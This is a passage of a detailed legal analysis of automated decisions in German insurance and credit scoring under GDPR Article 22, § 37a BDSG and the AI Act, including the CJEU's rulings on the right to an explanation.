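If someone other than the customer drives the car, such as his daughter, and brakes sharply, his premium rises. The decision about the discount concerns him, and his contract can justify it. But his daughter has no contract with the insurer, so the insurer needs a separate legal basis under Article 6 to record her driving.

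### Life and disability insurance

A teacher applies for disability insurance that would pay her €2,000 a month if she became unable to work. She states on the form that she had psychotherapy three years ago, after a divorce. The insurer's software offers her a contract that excludes mental illness.

The exclusion can affect her far more than €198 for a car. If depression later forces her to stop teaching, she receives nothing, and she may not find another insurer that will cover her without the exclusion. The software had only a ticked box, but an employee could ask her therapist for a report and learn that she recovered after six sessions.

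Because the decision uses health data, contractual necessity is not enough, and Article 22(4) requires explicit consent or a suitable law. In DATUREX's translation, § 37's rule on health data covers only "decisions under Subsection (1)", which are decisions on claims. This leaves explicit consent, with a human decision as a real alternative. An insurer could offer that alternative with a form that lets applicants choose between an answer from the software now and one from an underwriter within five working days, on the same terms.

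A single question about health is enough to trigger the stricter rule. A customer who wants accident insurance for a weekend gives the insurer health data even if he answers that he has no illnesses, because information about good health is also health data.

Insurers may also try to predict health without asking about it. Hänold describes a British insurer that replaced medical examinations with a model using hobbies, television habits and credit scores. A study by the consultancy Deloitte had found that such models were as good at indicating health risks as blood and urine tests. Article 22(4) should still apply, because if a model predicts illness well enough to replace a blood test, its output is information about the applicant's health.

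Fitness programmes use health data and monitor customers continuously, as telematics tariffs do. Hänold gives the example of Generali, which offered life and disability insurance customers discounts for exercise recorded by a fitness tracker. A better status in the programme could lower the net premium, and a worse one raised it. If software alone makes these adjustments using health data, the insurer needs explicit consent for them as well as for the original underwriting. A customer who stopped running because she broke a leg may want an employee to take that into account.

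### When a reinsurer takes the decision

An insurer often passes part of a risk on to another company, a reinsurer. GDV's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Anpassung des Datenschutzrechts* of February 2017 raised the case of a reinsurer whose software decides whether to cover a proposed contract. The decision binds only the two companies, but the first insurer may turn the applicant away because of it.

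Since the SCHUFA judgment, the reinsurer's answer may itself be an Article 22 decision if the first insurer draws strongly on it. In 2017 its effect on the applicant seemed indirect. The reinsurer has no contract with the applicant and, as GDV pointed out, no direct contact through which to ask for consent. The first insurer could obtain consent on the reinsurer's behalf, but its consent form would have to name the reinsurer and describe the decision. Without that consent, an employee of the reinsurer has to decide.

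### How much do German insurers automate?

There are no good public figures on the share of applications that German insurers decide without a person. In a study for a research project that ended in February 2019, Hänold found online applications in which software assessed the risk and decided on acceptance, exclusions and premium. She expected such processes to spread and described a trend towards using software for mass business and employees for individual cases, but she gave no percentages. GDV's 2024 statement also has no estimate of how many contracts software concluded.

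GDV maintains that the authorities' strict reading prevents automation, which is hard to reconcile with Hänold's description of insurers that already automated some decisions. Some insurers may have taken the legal risk, obtained consent or considered the effect too slight for Article 22. Without figures for each kind of insurance, it is impossible to tell how much business the ban hinders.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

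The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, check training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Insurers will have to assign competent staff to oversee the systems and assess their effects on fundamental rights before first using them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

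The classification covers only some of the products described here:

| Product | High-risk pricing system? | Main exception under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance priced from a form | No | Necessity, if Article 22 applies at all |
| Telematics tariff | No | Necessity or consent |
| Accident insurance with a health question | Probably not | Explicit consent |
| Life insurance | Yes, if the software is AI | Explicit consent |
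| Disability insurance | Probably, if the software is AI | Explicit consent |

The Act does not define "life and health insurance". Disability cover probably falls under that term because German life insurers sell it, whereas insurance law usually treats accident cover as a separate class. A credit score used in a motor quote can come from a high-risk system even though the quote does not, because the Act lists creditworthiness assessments separately.

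Article 22 covers both a program that only applies rules written by people, such as "exclude the spine after a slipped disc", and a model that has learned from 200,000 earlier applications. Only the model is an AI system under the AI Act.

The human oversight that the Act requires does not by itself take a decision outside the scope of Article 22, because it can mean that trained staff monitor the system and intervene when it goes wrong. The software could then exclude mental illness from the teacher's cover without anyone considering the application, and the decision would still be solely automated.

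### The dispute about widening § 37

In 2017, GDV asked the Bundestag to let software refuse claims in part. Under its 2024 proposal, § 37 would in principle also allow software to conclude and carry out insurance contracts if the insurer discloses the automation and the customer can have a person review the result. GDV argues that customers expect fast answers, and that employing staff for decisions that software could make causes delays and higher premiums. Neither its 2024 statement nor its statement on the GDPR gives a figure for the delay or the cost.

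Speed is a strong argument for automating the decision when a customer leaves on Friday and has nothing to report on the health form. It is a weaker argument for a teacher who wants cover for thirty years and can wait a week for an underwriter, but GDV's proposal would treat both customers the same way.

GDV and the authorities disagree mainly about when a person should become involved. GDV thinks a review after the decision is enough. According to GDV, the authorities want customers to be able to choose a human decision beforehand, and base this on the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent. A later review helps only those who ask for one. When the Deutscher Bundestag's legal affairs committee estimated the cost of the new scoring rule, it roughly assumed that about 5 per cent of people with an unfavourable result from a credit agency would contest it. If insurance applicants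 behaved similarly, about 19 out of 20 unfavourable decisions would never reach an employee.

The consumer federation vzbv objected in 2017 that § 37 went beyond what the GDPR allows. This objection is stronger against GDV's wider version. The EU legislature dealt with the conclusion of contracts in Article 22(2)(a), which allows automation only where it is necessary. A German law that dropped this condition for a whole industry would remove most of its effect. However, authorisation by law is a separate exception with no such condition, and § 37a uses it for contracts too. A wider § 37 might therefore be lawful for motor insurance if it had strong safeguards.

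For health data, GDV would also have to identify a substantial public interest. As with claims, that is easier to argue for private health insurance than for an accident policy bought before a sports weekend.

GDV also wants a general permission to process health data and suggests § 11a of Austria's Insurance Contract Act as a model. It says that Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, among others, have similar provisions. Such a permission would let insurers process the data without a consent form. It would satisfy Article 22(4) only if it rested on a substantial public interest, and GDV reports that some of the foreign laws rest on other grounds, so insurers might still need consent for automated decisions based on the data.

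In its statement on the GDPR, GDV goes further and proposes replacing the ban with transparency and a right to review. It cites the AI Act as a model because the Act permits even high-risk systems under certain conditions. But the Act does not treat motor pricing as high-risk, and its main duties for life insurance will not apply until December 2027. If the ban were removed now, life insurance applicants would lose its protection before those duties applied.

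### What Parliament did in 2026

Parliament adopted none of these demands and left § 37 as it was. In its explanation of § 37a, the committee mentions insurance only to say that special rules on risk assessment in that industry remain unaffected if they govern solely automated decisions. This preserves any such rules but does not create a new permission.

The outcome was probably not a considered rejection, although GDV and vzbv both sent experts to the committee's hearing on 3 November 2025. The Bundestag's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister) records GDV's aims for the consumer credit bill under *Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie (nationale Umsetzung)* (2024). That entry's title mentions a waiting period and a "right to be forgotten" for former cancer patients, but not § 37.

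In a resolution recommended together with the bill, the committee criticised insurers for refusing to cover people who had recovered from cancer, or charging them more, even where doctors no longer saw a higher risk. It asked the government to draft a law under which these people would not have to disclose the illness after a medically justified period. Other countries usually set this period at ten years, or five if the person fell ill young. All parliamentary groups on the committee except the AfD supported the resolution.

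Such a law could help some applicants more than a human reviewer would. An underwriter following the insurer's guidelines may refuse a former patient just as the software does, but neither could use a diagnosis the applicant no longer has to disclose.

In the version of 30 June 2026, Lobbyregister's *Digitalisierungstaugliches Datenschutzrecht* (2024) still records GDV's position that the ban is outdated, and Lobbyregister's *Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten in der Versicherungswirtschaft* (2024) repeats the request for permission to process health data. The European Commission has proposed letting companies automate contract decisions that a person could also take. This would give motor insurers much of what they want, but it would not help with the teacher's application because it leaves Article 22(4) unchanged.

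## The German rule for credit scoring

Since 20 November 2026, § 37a BDSG has given SCHUFA and the banks that use its scores an exception to the ban in Article 22, as long as the scores leave out certain data, such as the applicant's age and address. Before that, they could only try to rely on § 31 BDSG, which did not mention automated decisions.

### What § 31 required of a score

§ 31 dealt with scores that predict how a person will behave and that a company uses to decide about a contract with that person. A company could use such a score only if

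- it complied with data-protection law in general,
- the data were demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method,
- the calculation did not rely exclusively on address data, and
- the person had received advance notice if the calculation included their address.

For credit agencies' scores, § 31 also limited which unpaid debts could count.

The rule on addresses was easy to avoid because a score based 99 per cent on the postcode and 1 per cent on payment history met the condition. In April 2026, the Bundestag's legal affairs committee recommended abolishing § 31, citing this loophole and the risk of discrimination.

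### Why EU law might not have allowed § 31

The Wiesbaden court that heard OQ's case had serious doubts about § 31. It asked the CJEU whether the GDPR prevents a national law from attaching further conditions to the use of scores. The CJEU did not need to answer this question, but the requirements it set for national laws strengthened those doubts.

§ 31 was open to challenge whichever way the CJEU decided. If calculating a score was not an Article 22 decision, the opening clause did not apply, and Germany had no power to add conditions to those in Article 6. If it was, § 31 could in principle rest on the opening clause, but it regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation, and gave people no right to a human reviewer or to contest the result. Its place in the BDSG's chapter on legal bases for processing data also suggested that it dealt with Article 6.

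The law firm Heuking wrote in January 2026 that the CJEU's rulings had called the German rule into question. But § 31 remained in the statute for almost three years after the SCHUFA judgment, so agencies had to either rely on a doubtful exception or find another.

### From the 2024 draft to the act of 2026

The federal government proposed replacing § 31 with a new § 37a in its bill of 27 March 2024 (Bundestag paper 20/10859). It wanted to respond to the SCHUFA judgment and act on a promise in its coalition agreement to examine how credit scoring could become more transparent. The German Bar Association (DAV) called the quick reaction sensible. According to Universität Bonn's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, the bill's two core subjects were scoring and a formal role for the joint conference of data-protection authorities.

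The Bundestag's interior committee consulted ten experts. The science news service idw reports that they agreed that Germany needed new rules but disagreed about the provisions on scoring. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2025.

The next government did not change § 31 in its consumer credit bill of September 2025, which the Bundestag published as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2025). The legal affairs committee held its public hearing in November, before the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, added § 37a through an amendment. The committee recommended it on 15 April 2026 in paper 21/5381. The Greens abstained on the amendment, although they called the new scoring rule overdue. The Bundestag passed the bill on 17 April, according to the SPD-Fraktion's *Umsetzung der EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

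The starting date of § 37a comes from the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225. Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Germany missed the first deadline by about six months but met the second. The directive does not require § 37a, but the committee chose the same date for it so that companies had time to adapt and all the new rules on credit checks took effect together.

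### Which scores § 37a covers

Under the enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, § 37a(1) lifts the ban when a company creates or uses

- a score about a particular future behaviour, in order to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person (no. 1), or
- a credit agency's score about a person's ability and willingness to pay that takes account of information about claims (no. 2).

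The words "creates or uses" cover both SCHUFA's calculation and the bank's refusal, which § 31 did not clearly do.

No. 1 is not limited to credit. An online shop could rely on it for a score that predicts whether a customer will send back most of an order. An employer's estimate of how long an applicant will stay in the job also seems to fit the wording, although the committee mainly expected scores about payment. Software that ranks applications by how well they match a job advertisement does not predict anybody's behaviour, so the employer needs another exception for the ranking.

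The conditions on data apply to how the score is created. Suppose a bank buys a score that ignores addresses, but its own software then refuses everyone from certain postcodes. The better view is that § 37a exempts only the part of the decision that rests on the score. Otherwise banks could still use postcodes through a separate rule.

### Which data are off limits

§ 37a(2) bans four groups of data from the calculation. The committee's report gives reasons for each and names some uses that remain possible outside the score:

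| Banned data | Committee's reason | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Special-category data | Particular risk of discrimination | No example given |
| Age, sex, name and personal data from social networks | Considerable risks, including discrimination | Using a name to answer a request for information |
| Payments into and out of bank accounts | They reveal a great deal about how someone lives | Income checks that other laws require |
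| Address data | § 31 did not take enough account of discrimination | Writing to the person, or comparing addresses to detect fraud |

The ban on account data needs the most care, because consumer credit law requires a bank to consider an applicant's income and spending. A clerk may therefore read her account statements. Software may also check whether the monthly instalment is below, for example, 35 per cent of the income she entered on the form, because this calculation uses a fixed limit and produces no probability value. But under § 37a, a program may not use her rent payments and restaurant bills to calculate a score.

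The section bans the use of particular data, but not of other data that closely track them. A 20-year-old cannot have had a credit card for ten years, so a formula that gives higher scores for long-held credit cards also favors older people. A telephone area code roughly indicates where someone lives. It is unclear whether an agency may use the number of years someone has lived at the same address. That number does not reveal whether the address is in a poor district, but an agency can calculate it only from address data, and the committee wanted a ban without exceptions.

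Three further conditions apply. The score must not concern a minor, and the data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, as before. The company may not use the score for other purposes. For example, a bank that obtained a score to decide on a loan could not use it to choose who receives an advertisement. This restriction covers only the score, so the underlying data may still be used for fraud prevention or risk management if general data-protection law allows it.

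### When an unpaid bill may count

Under § 37a(3), a credit agency may count an overdue debt in its score only if one of five conditions is met:

1. There is a final or provisionally enforceable judgment, or another document that allows enforcement, such as a court settlement.
2. The debt has been established in insolvency proceedings, and the debtor did not dispute it at the hearing.
3. The debtor has expressly acknowledged it.
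4. The creditor has sent at least two written reminders after the due date, the first at least four weeks ago, and has warned the debtor that an agency might take the debt into account. The debtor has not disputed it.
5. The creditor could end the contract without notice because of the arrears and has given the same warning.

Suppose a phone bill of €80 falls due on 1 March. The company sends a reminder with the warning on 10 March and another on 24 March. Under the fourth condition, the bill may count from 7 April. If the customer writes on 30 March that she cancelled the contract in January, the bill cannot count under this condition, even if she turns out to be wrong. The company would have to obtain a judgment or meet another of the conditions.

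These limits apply only to credit agencies' scores under no. 2. A shop that calculates its own score under no. 1 may include a bill the customer disputes, as long as the data it uses are accurate and relevant. This seems hard to justify, because an unfounded claim is no better as evidence when the creditor calculates the score.

### What the person can find out

Anyone who creates a score under § 37a must tell the person on request which of their data and what criteria went into it, how the most influential criteria were weighted, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. The company normally has a month to answer and must keep the information for a year. In *Schufa*, Schaaf (2026) presents the disclosure of the strongest influences as the main change for consumers.

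The committee suggested explaining how meaningful a score is by stating a Gini coefficient and comparing the score with those of other groups. The coefficient is 0 if the scoring formula separates good payers from bad ones no better than chance, and 1 if it separates them perfectly. It describes the whole formula, so somebody with a score of 91 per cent would not know how reliable her own result is. The comparison with other groups is probably more useful to her.

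### A score with and without the postcode

Suppose an agency uses payment history to estimate how likely someone is to repay. It then adds 2 percentage points for people in district A and subtracts 4 for people in district B. Two-thirds of the population live in A and one-third in B, so the adjustments average to zero. A bank automatically lends to people whose adjusted estimate is 94 per cent or more.

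| Applicant | Payment history alone | With postcode | Before 20 November 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with one late bill, district B | 95 per cent | 91 per cent | Refused | Approved |
| Man with the same history, district A | 95 per cent | 97 per cent | Approved | Approved |
| Man with an unpaid debt, district A | 92 per cent | 94 per cent | Approved | Refused |

Under § 31, the agency could use the woman's postcode because her payment history also counted, provided that she had received notice. She was refused the loan because of her address. Under § 37a, the agency has to leave the postcode out, so she gets the loan. The man with the unpaid debt loses the advantage his address gave him. Whether the agency may count his debt depends on the five conditions, which are largely the same as before.

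The change means that more of the bank's borrowers fail to repay. Suppose 300 applicants have the woman's payment history, 200 in district A and 100 in B. Before the change, the bank lent only to the 200 in A, and 6 of them failed to repay. Now it lends to all 300, and 15 fail to repay. But 91 of the 100 applicants in B do repay, and the bank used to reject them because of their neighbours.

The bank may recover its losses through higher interest rates or look for better information about payment history. In either case, people in district B are no longer the only ones disadvantaged by the agency's uncertainty about them.

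### What the Consumer Credit Directive adds

Germany implemented the directive's rules on automated credit checks mainly in § 30 BDSG. If a check includes automated processing of personal data, the borrower can require the lender to involve a person. She can then demand an explanation of the check, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and have the lender review the check and the lender's decision. The lender must tell her about these rights once the automated processing is complete.

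"Includes" is a much lower threshold than "solely" in Article 22. If a clerk spent twenty minutes on the application, the refusal may fall outside Article 22, but the applicant can still demand an explanation and a review if software calculated part of the result. This helps people whose clerk repeated the software's mistake. However, § 30 does not require a different employee to carry out the review.

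When a lender refuses a loan after an automated check, it must tell the applicant that the check was automated, that they have a right to a human review, and how to contest the refusal. If a credit agency's information led to the refusal, the lender must also pass on that information and identify the database and the categories of data. A bank that personalises an offer by automated means must tell the customer. The woman who is offered 11 per cent interest instead of 6 would learn that software had tailored the offer to her, though the bank need not explain why in this notice.

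The right to a human review covers ordinary consumer loans, but not mortgages, flats or phone contracts. It also covers "buy now, pay later" services and loans under €200, which the Hamburg financial research institute iff (2026) considers probably the most important extension in the directive. Purchases on invoice mostly remain exempt. The exemption applies if the shop gives customers at most 50 days to pay, or 14 days if it is a large online seller, and charges no interest, no lender is involved, and late payment costs little.

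Lenders that fail to give the required notices can be fined under the BDSG. Consumer associations can also sue over breaches of §§ 30 and 37a, so one court case can stop a practice that affects thousands of applicants.

### The data-protection authorities' decision of 26 November 2026

If a loan officer makes a real decision with the help of a score, § 37a does not apply directly, because the bank does not need an exception to Article 22. The Datenschutzkonferenz nevertheless wants companies to take account of the new limits. Its decision on § 37a describes them as a guiding choice by the legislature that matters for comparable scoring outside Article 22.

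A company's legal basis under Article 6 determines how it has to consider the limits. If it relies on legitimate interests, it should consider the reasons behind the lists of banned data and permitted debts when it weighs its interests against the person's. If it relies on a contract or a legal obligation, it must consider the lists when it examines whether using the data is necessary.

In the two-district example, an agency that still wanted to sell a score that uses the postcode to banks with loan officers would have to justify it. It could argue that using the postcode prevents 9 bad loans among 100 applicants in district B. But the postcode would also count against the 91 who repay, and parliament has identified a risk of discrimination. The agency may find it simpler to use one formula for all its customers, especially because it cannot see whether a bank's loan officers really make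 their own decisions.

The authorities' approach is compatible with the SCHUFA judgment as long as the lists remain one consideration among several. An authority that prohibited every use of addresses in scoring because § 37a lists them would apply the German conditions to cases that the opening clause does not cover. That would bring back one of the main objections to § 31.

### Objections from industry and consumers

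The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supports the aim of legal certainty but thinks § 37a does not achieve it. In its comments on the coalition's draft, it objected that an absolute ban on address and account data endangers fraud prevention and harms consumers. The objection about account data has some merit, because someone who has just moved to Germany has no credit history, and regular salary payments might be the best evidence that she can repay.

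On fraud, the committee's report responds that comparing addresses in online trade does not fall under § 37a. If so, the section's ban on using address data does not apply to a fraud-detection service, but the service also cannot rely on the section's exception to the prohibition on automated decisions. If a shop's software automatically cancels every order the service flags, and the cancellation affects customers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, both the shop and the service need another exception.

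In a letter to a member of parliament, the credit agency CRIF (2024) objected that the 2024 version did not define when a company draws strongly on a score, left its scope unclear and protected companies' trade secrets unequally. The enacted text does not define strong reliance either, but an agency can avoid this uncertainty by complying with § 37a for every score it sells. The dispute over trade secrets is more lasting, because § 37a(4) requires disclosure of the main weightings without mentioning trade secrets.

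The telecoms association VATM wanted the BDSG to provide clear legal grounds for using credit data, according to Lobbyregister's *Rechtssichere Rahmenbedingungen für Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfungen im Zuge der Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2025). § 37a does not provide them, and under the SCHUFA judgment it could hardly have done so for private companies that rely on legitimate interests.

Consumer organisations had mainly asked for transparency. The federation vzbv called its statement for the 2024 hearing *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern* ("Enshrine fair and transparent credit scoring in law"). Bavaria's consumer advice centre wanted to preserve the right of access, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2024). The duties to disclose data, weightings and recipients meet much of this demand.

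In the legal affairs committee, the AfD raised an objection that should also worry consumer groups. § 37a leaves the consent exception in place, so lenders may ask applicants to agree to the use of banned data in return for better terms. The rules on free consent limit this, because a lender must offer a real alternative. But an applicant who needs money may still agree in order to get a lower interest rate. Applicants whose data look good will agree first, and lenders might then become suspicious of everyone who refuses.

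### Does § 37a meet the CJEU's requirements?

§ 37a comes much closer than § 31 did:

| Requirement for a national law | German provision | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention, own view, challenge | § 37a(5) | Duty to tell people about these rights only for consumer loans |
| Sound statistical methods | § 37a(2) no. 3 | No independent check before use |
| Accurate data and few errors | § 37a(3), and § 30 for credit databases | No required rate of correct predictions |
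| Data security | General rules of the GDPR | Nothing specific to scoring |
| Protection against discrimination | § 37a(2) no. 1 | Other data can stand in for age or address |

The rights in § 37a(5) apply separately to each company's decision, so the woman can contest the score with SCHUFA and the refusal with the bank. The committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year and allowed 15 minutes for each, including collecting the data and writing the reply, which leaves little time for a person to think about the case. The committee also assumed that only about a dozen companies would be affected. That may be right for credit agencies, but it leaves out the banks and shops that use their scores.

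§ 37a excludes special-category data, so it does not have to meet the stricter conditions of Article 22(4). Its wording is still a problem because paragraph 2 says that companies "may only" create or use scores under certain conditions, which sounds like a general rule on when scoring is lawful. According to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), CRIF considered the earlier draft partly contrary to EU law. Courts can avoid the conflict by reading the conditions only as limits on the exception, as the committee and the data-protection authorities do. On that reading, a company that breaks the conditions loses the § 37a exception but may still rely on consent or contractual necessity.

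Lenders might also argue that the ban on using addresses conflicts with the Consumer Credit Directive, which generally does not let member states adopt stricter consumer protection. The directive excludes special-category and social-network data from credit checks, but not addresses. The best reply is that § 37a only sets the conditions under which software may decide alone, and does not prescribe how a bank checks credit. Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR leaves those conditions to national law.

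If a court rejected this reply, lenders would not necessarily benefit, because the data bans are among the safeguards that justify the exception. Without them, the exception might fail, and banks and agencies would then have to rely on consent or contractual necessity, as they did when § 31 was in doubt.

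## The rights to an explanation, a human reviewer and a challenge

The woman whose €5,000 loan the bank's software refused can ask why, have an employee review her case and contest the result. The explanation matters most because she can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. Until February 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled her to the reasons for her own refusal or only to a general description of the software.

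### Notice beforehand and information on request

The bank's first duty arises before any decision. Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to inform her when it collects her data, which in practice means on the application form. Article 14 covers data that a company obtains from someone else, such as the unpaid bills that phone companies report to SCHUFA. The company must then inform the person within a month at the latest, with some exceptions. Under both articles, a company that makes Article 22 decisions has to say so and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person.

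The notice comes before any decision, so it can only be general. A bank might write: "Our software refuses applications with a credit score below 94 per cent. No employee reads them unless you ask." An applicant would learn more from these two sentences than from a page about modern statistical procedures.

Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words for information that a person can request at any time, free of charge and normally within a month. If she asks after the refusal, the bank can tell her much more because it knows her data and the result. She has to wait for a refusal anyway to get the details of SCHUFA's calculation, since the BGH ruled in October 2026 that access to them depends on an actual decision.

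The duty to explain covers every Article 22 decision, including those that no exception permits. A bank must therefore explain an automated refusal even if it was not allowed to automate the decision.

### The dispute about a right to an explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi started the dispute with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR requires only the first kind. Article 22(3) lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not binding. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is a decision, so they cannot require reasons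 for one. Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so it should mean the same.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if a person without technical training can use it, above all to exercise her other rights under the GDPR. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision, because a precise description of the system, combined with the applicant's data, shows why she got her result.

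The sceptics were right about Articles 13 and 14, but their extension of the argument to Article 15 is weak, because the same words can require more information from a company that already knows the outcome. Selbst and Powles's point about combining the description with the data works well for a simple points table, but less well for a model with thousands of variables, where an applicant learns very little about her own case from a general description.

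### The refused phone contract in case C-203/22

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused the claimant, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B). The Austrian data-protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic involved. D&B challenged the order, relying on its trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

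That ruling became final, but CK still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused to do so because it thought D&B had already provided enough information. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed a contradiction. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), the information D&B sent CK gave her a particularly high rating, but the profile used to reject her showed her as unable to afford even €10 a month.

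The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed

- the data about her that D&B had used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value D&B had given her for each factor, and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to supply comparable profiles of at least 25 other people so that she could check the answer. This would have revealed other people's data and much of D&B's method, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much information CK could demand.

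The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, mainly because the information is meant to let them state their view and contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. D&B therefore had to explain to CK the profile that led to the refusal, including why it differed from the result she had received.

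The sceptics were right that Article 22(3) contains no right to an explanation. The judges found the right in Article 15 instead, and used recital 71 only to interpret that article.

#### Why a formula is not enough

According to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Suppose D&B had sent CK the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where p is the probability that she will pay and z is the sum of forty weighted values. She could use those values to check the arithmetic, but she could hardly tell which entry had lost her the contract. The complexity of a company's calculation does not, however, release it from the duty to explain.

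The English text of the judgment requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", which is important because people learn little from a list of data alone.

The CJEU suggested telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which lawyers and computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed this method with Chris Russell, soon after denying that the GDPR required any explanation of individual decisions. The CJEU said that a national court could find such an explanation sufficient, so companies may choose another method.

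The judges did not adopt the expert's list. CK can use the general right of access to check whether the data about her are correct, but she does not get the comparison profiles. She therefore cannot reliably tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one, and D&B's first answer shows that this danger is real. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) asked in *Explaining credit scores* whether the ruling improves transparency. On this point, it does so only if an authority or court checks the company's answer.

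### Who decides about trade secrets

In a judgment of 28 January 2014 under the old BDSG, the BGH held that SCHUFA had to tell a claimant which data about her had gone into her score, but not how it had calculated the score from them. Blasek (2025) lists the formula, the weights and the comparison groups as the secrets the BGH protected. Comparison groups are sets of people with similar records whose past payments SCHUFA uses for its prediction.

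The CJEU held that if D&B thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must hand the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. Austria had a rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because a member state may not fix the result of this balancing in advance.

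How much the company has to hand over is unsettled. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* reports that some commentators think the authority must see the entire secret, while others want to limit what it receives. The law firm advises companies to find ways to explain their algorithms without revealing the secret. That seems sensible, since a bank can tell an applicant that it refused her loan because of an unpaid bill without disclosing its formula.

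§ 37a BDSG could also conflict with the ban on fixing the result in advance, because its duty to disclose the main weightings has no exception for trade secrets. An agency could argue that this fixes the balance in the applicant's favour, just as the Austrian rule fixed it in the company's. The better answer is that the agency is free not to use the exception in § 37a, and accepts the duty to disclose if it chooses to let software decide under it.

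### What courts and authorities have required since

#### Germany

Two months after the CJEU's judgment, the LG Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to state which stored data it had used to calculate each score, how it had used them and how much weight it had given each item. The court rejected trade secrecy as a defence.

The Wiesbaden administrative court was more cautious when it finally decided OQ's case in late 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* gives details that the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment left out. OQ had applied for €5,000 from TeamBank's EasyCredit service in July 2018. SCHUFA used a formula made for TeamBank to calculate her score of 85.96 per cent, which was classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". She had no negative entries and had met her mortgage commitments.

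The court ruled that SCHUFA has to

- say which of her data it used and whether they included information about her neighbourhood,
- rank them by their influence on the score,
- explain why they help to predict payment,
- describe how changes in the data would have altered the score, and
- explain why 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk.

SCHUFA may keep its formula, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret. According to the Saarland chamber of commerce, IHK Saarland, the Hessian data-protection commissioner must act against SCHUFA but may choose how.

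Compared with the BGH's judgment of 2014, the position is now as follows:

| Information | BGH in 2014 | Since C-203/22 |
|---|---|---|
| Data used about the person | SCHUFA must disclose them | The company must disclose them |
| Weights | Secret | The company must explain their effect, but German courts differ on exact figures |
| Comparison groups | Secret | Secret according to the Wiesbaden court |
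| Formula | Secret | Not required, and not enough by itself |

The Wiesbaden solution suits most applicants because a ranking with examples is easier to use than a coefficient of −0.37, but exact weights are more useful to a consumer organisation that wants to test the formula for discrimination.

#### Austria

On 11 March 2025, Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association that represents credit agencies. The authority expects explanations to address the individual case and thinks a general description is probably not enough. Agencies that invoke trade secrets may have to disclose them to the authority, and those that do not answer or cooperate risk a fine.

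Later in 2025, Austria's federal administrative court resumed the case about payment methods that it had suspended the year before, and applied the CJEU's judgment. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had denied making automated decisions. The court disagreed because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores, and it found that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h).

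That year, the data-protection authority reprimanded both the agency KSV1870 and the supplier over the refused energy contract. According to noyb, both must now explain their decisions intelligibly. This is a practical answer to the problem of divided knowledge, because the agency can explain the score and the supplier can explain how it used the score.

In four rulings between December 2025 and June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, limited the right to people about whom a company had made a decision, much as the BGH did in Germany.

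Companies sometimes supply an explanation only once a case is in court, which can end the dispute. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025) did not treat the dispute as over where the data-protection authority had objected that the new explanation was still incomplete. Otherwise a company could wait for years, send a vague letter and avoid a ruling on that letter.

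### A sample explanation

The following letter would probably meet the requirements of C-203/22. The figures are invented, for a credit agency that adds or subtracts percentage points for each entry.

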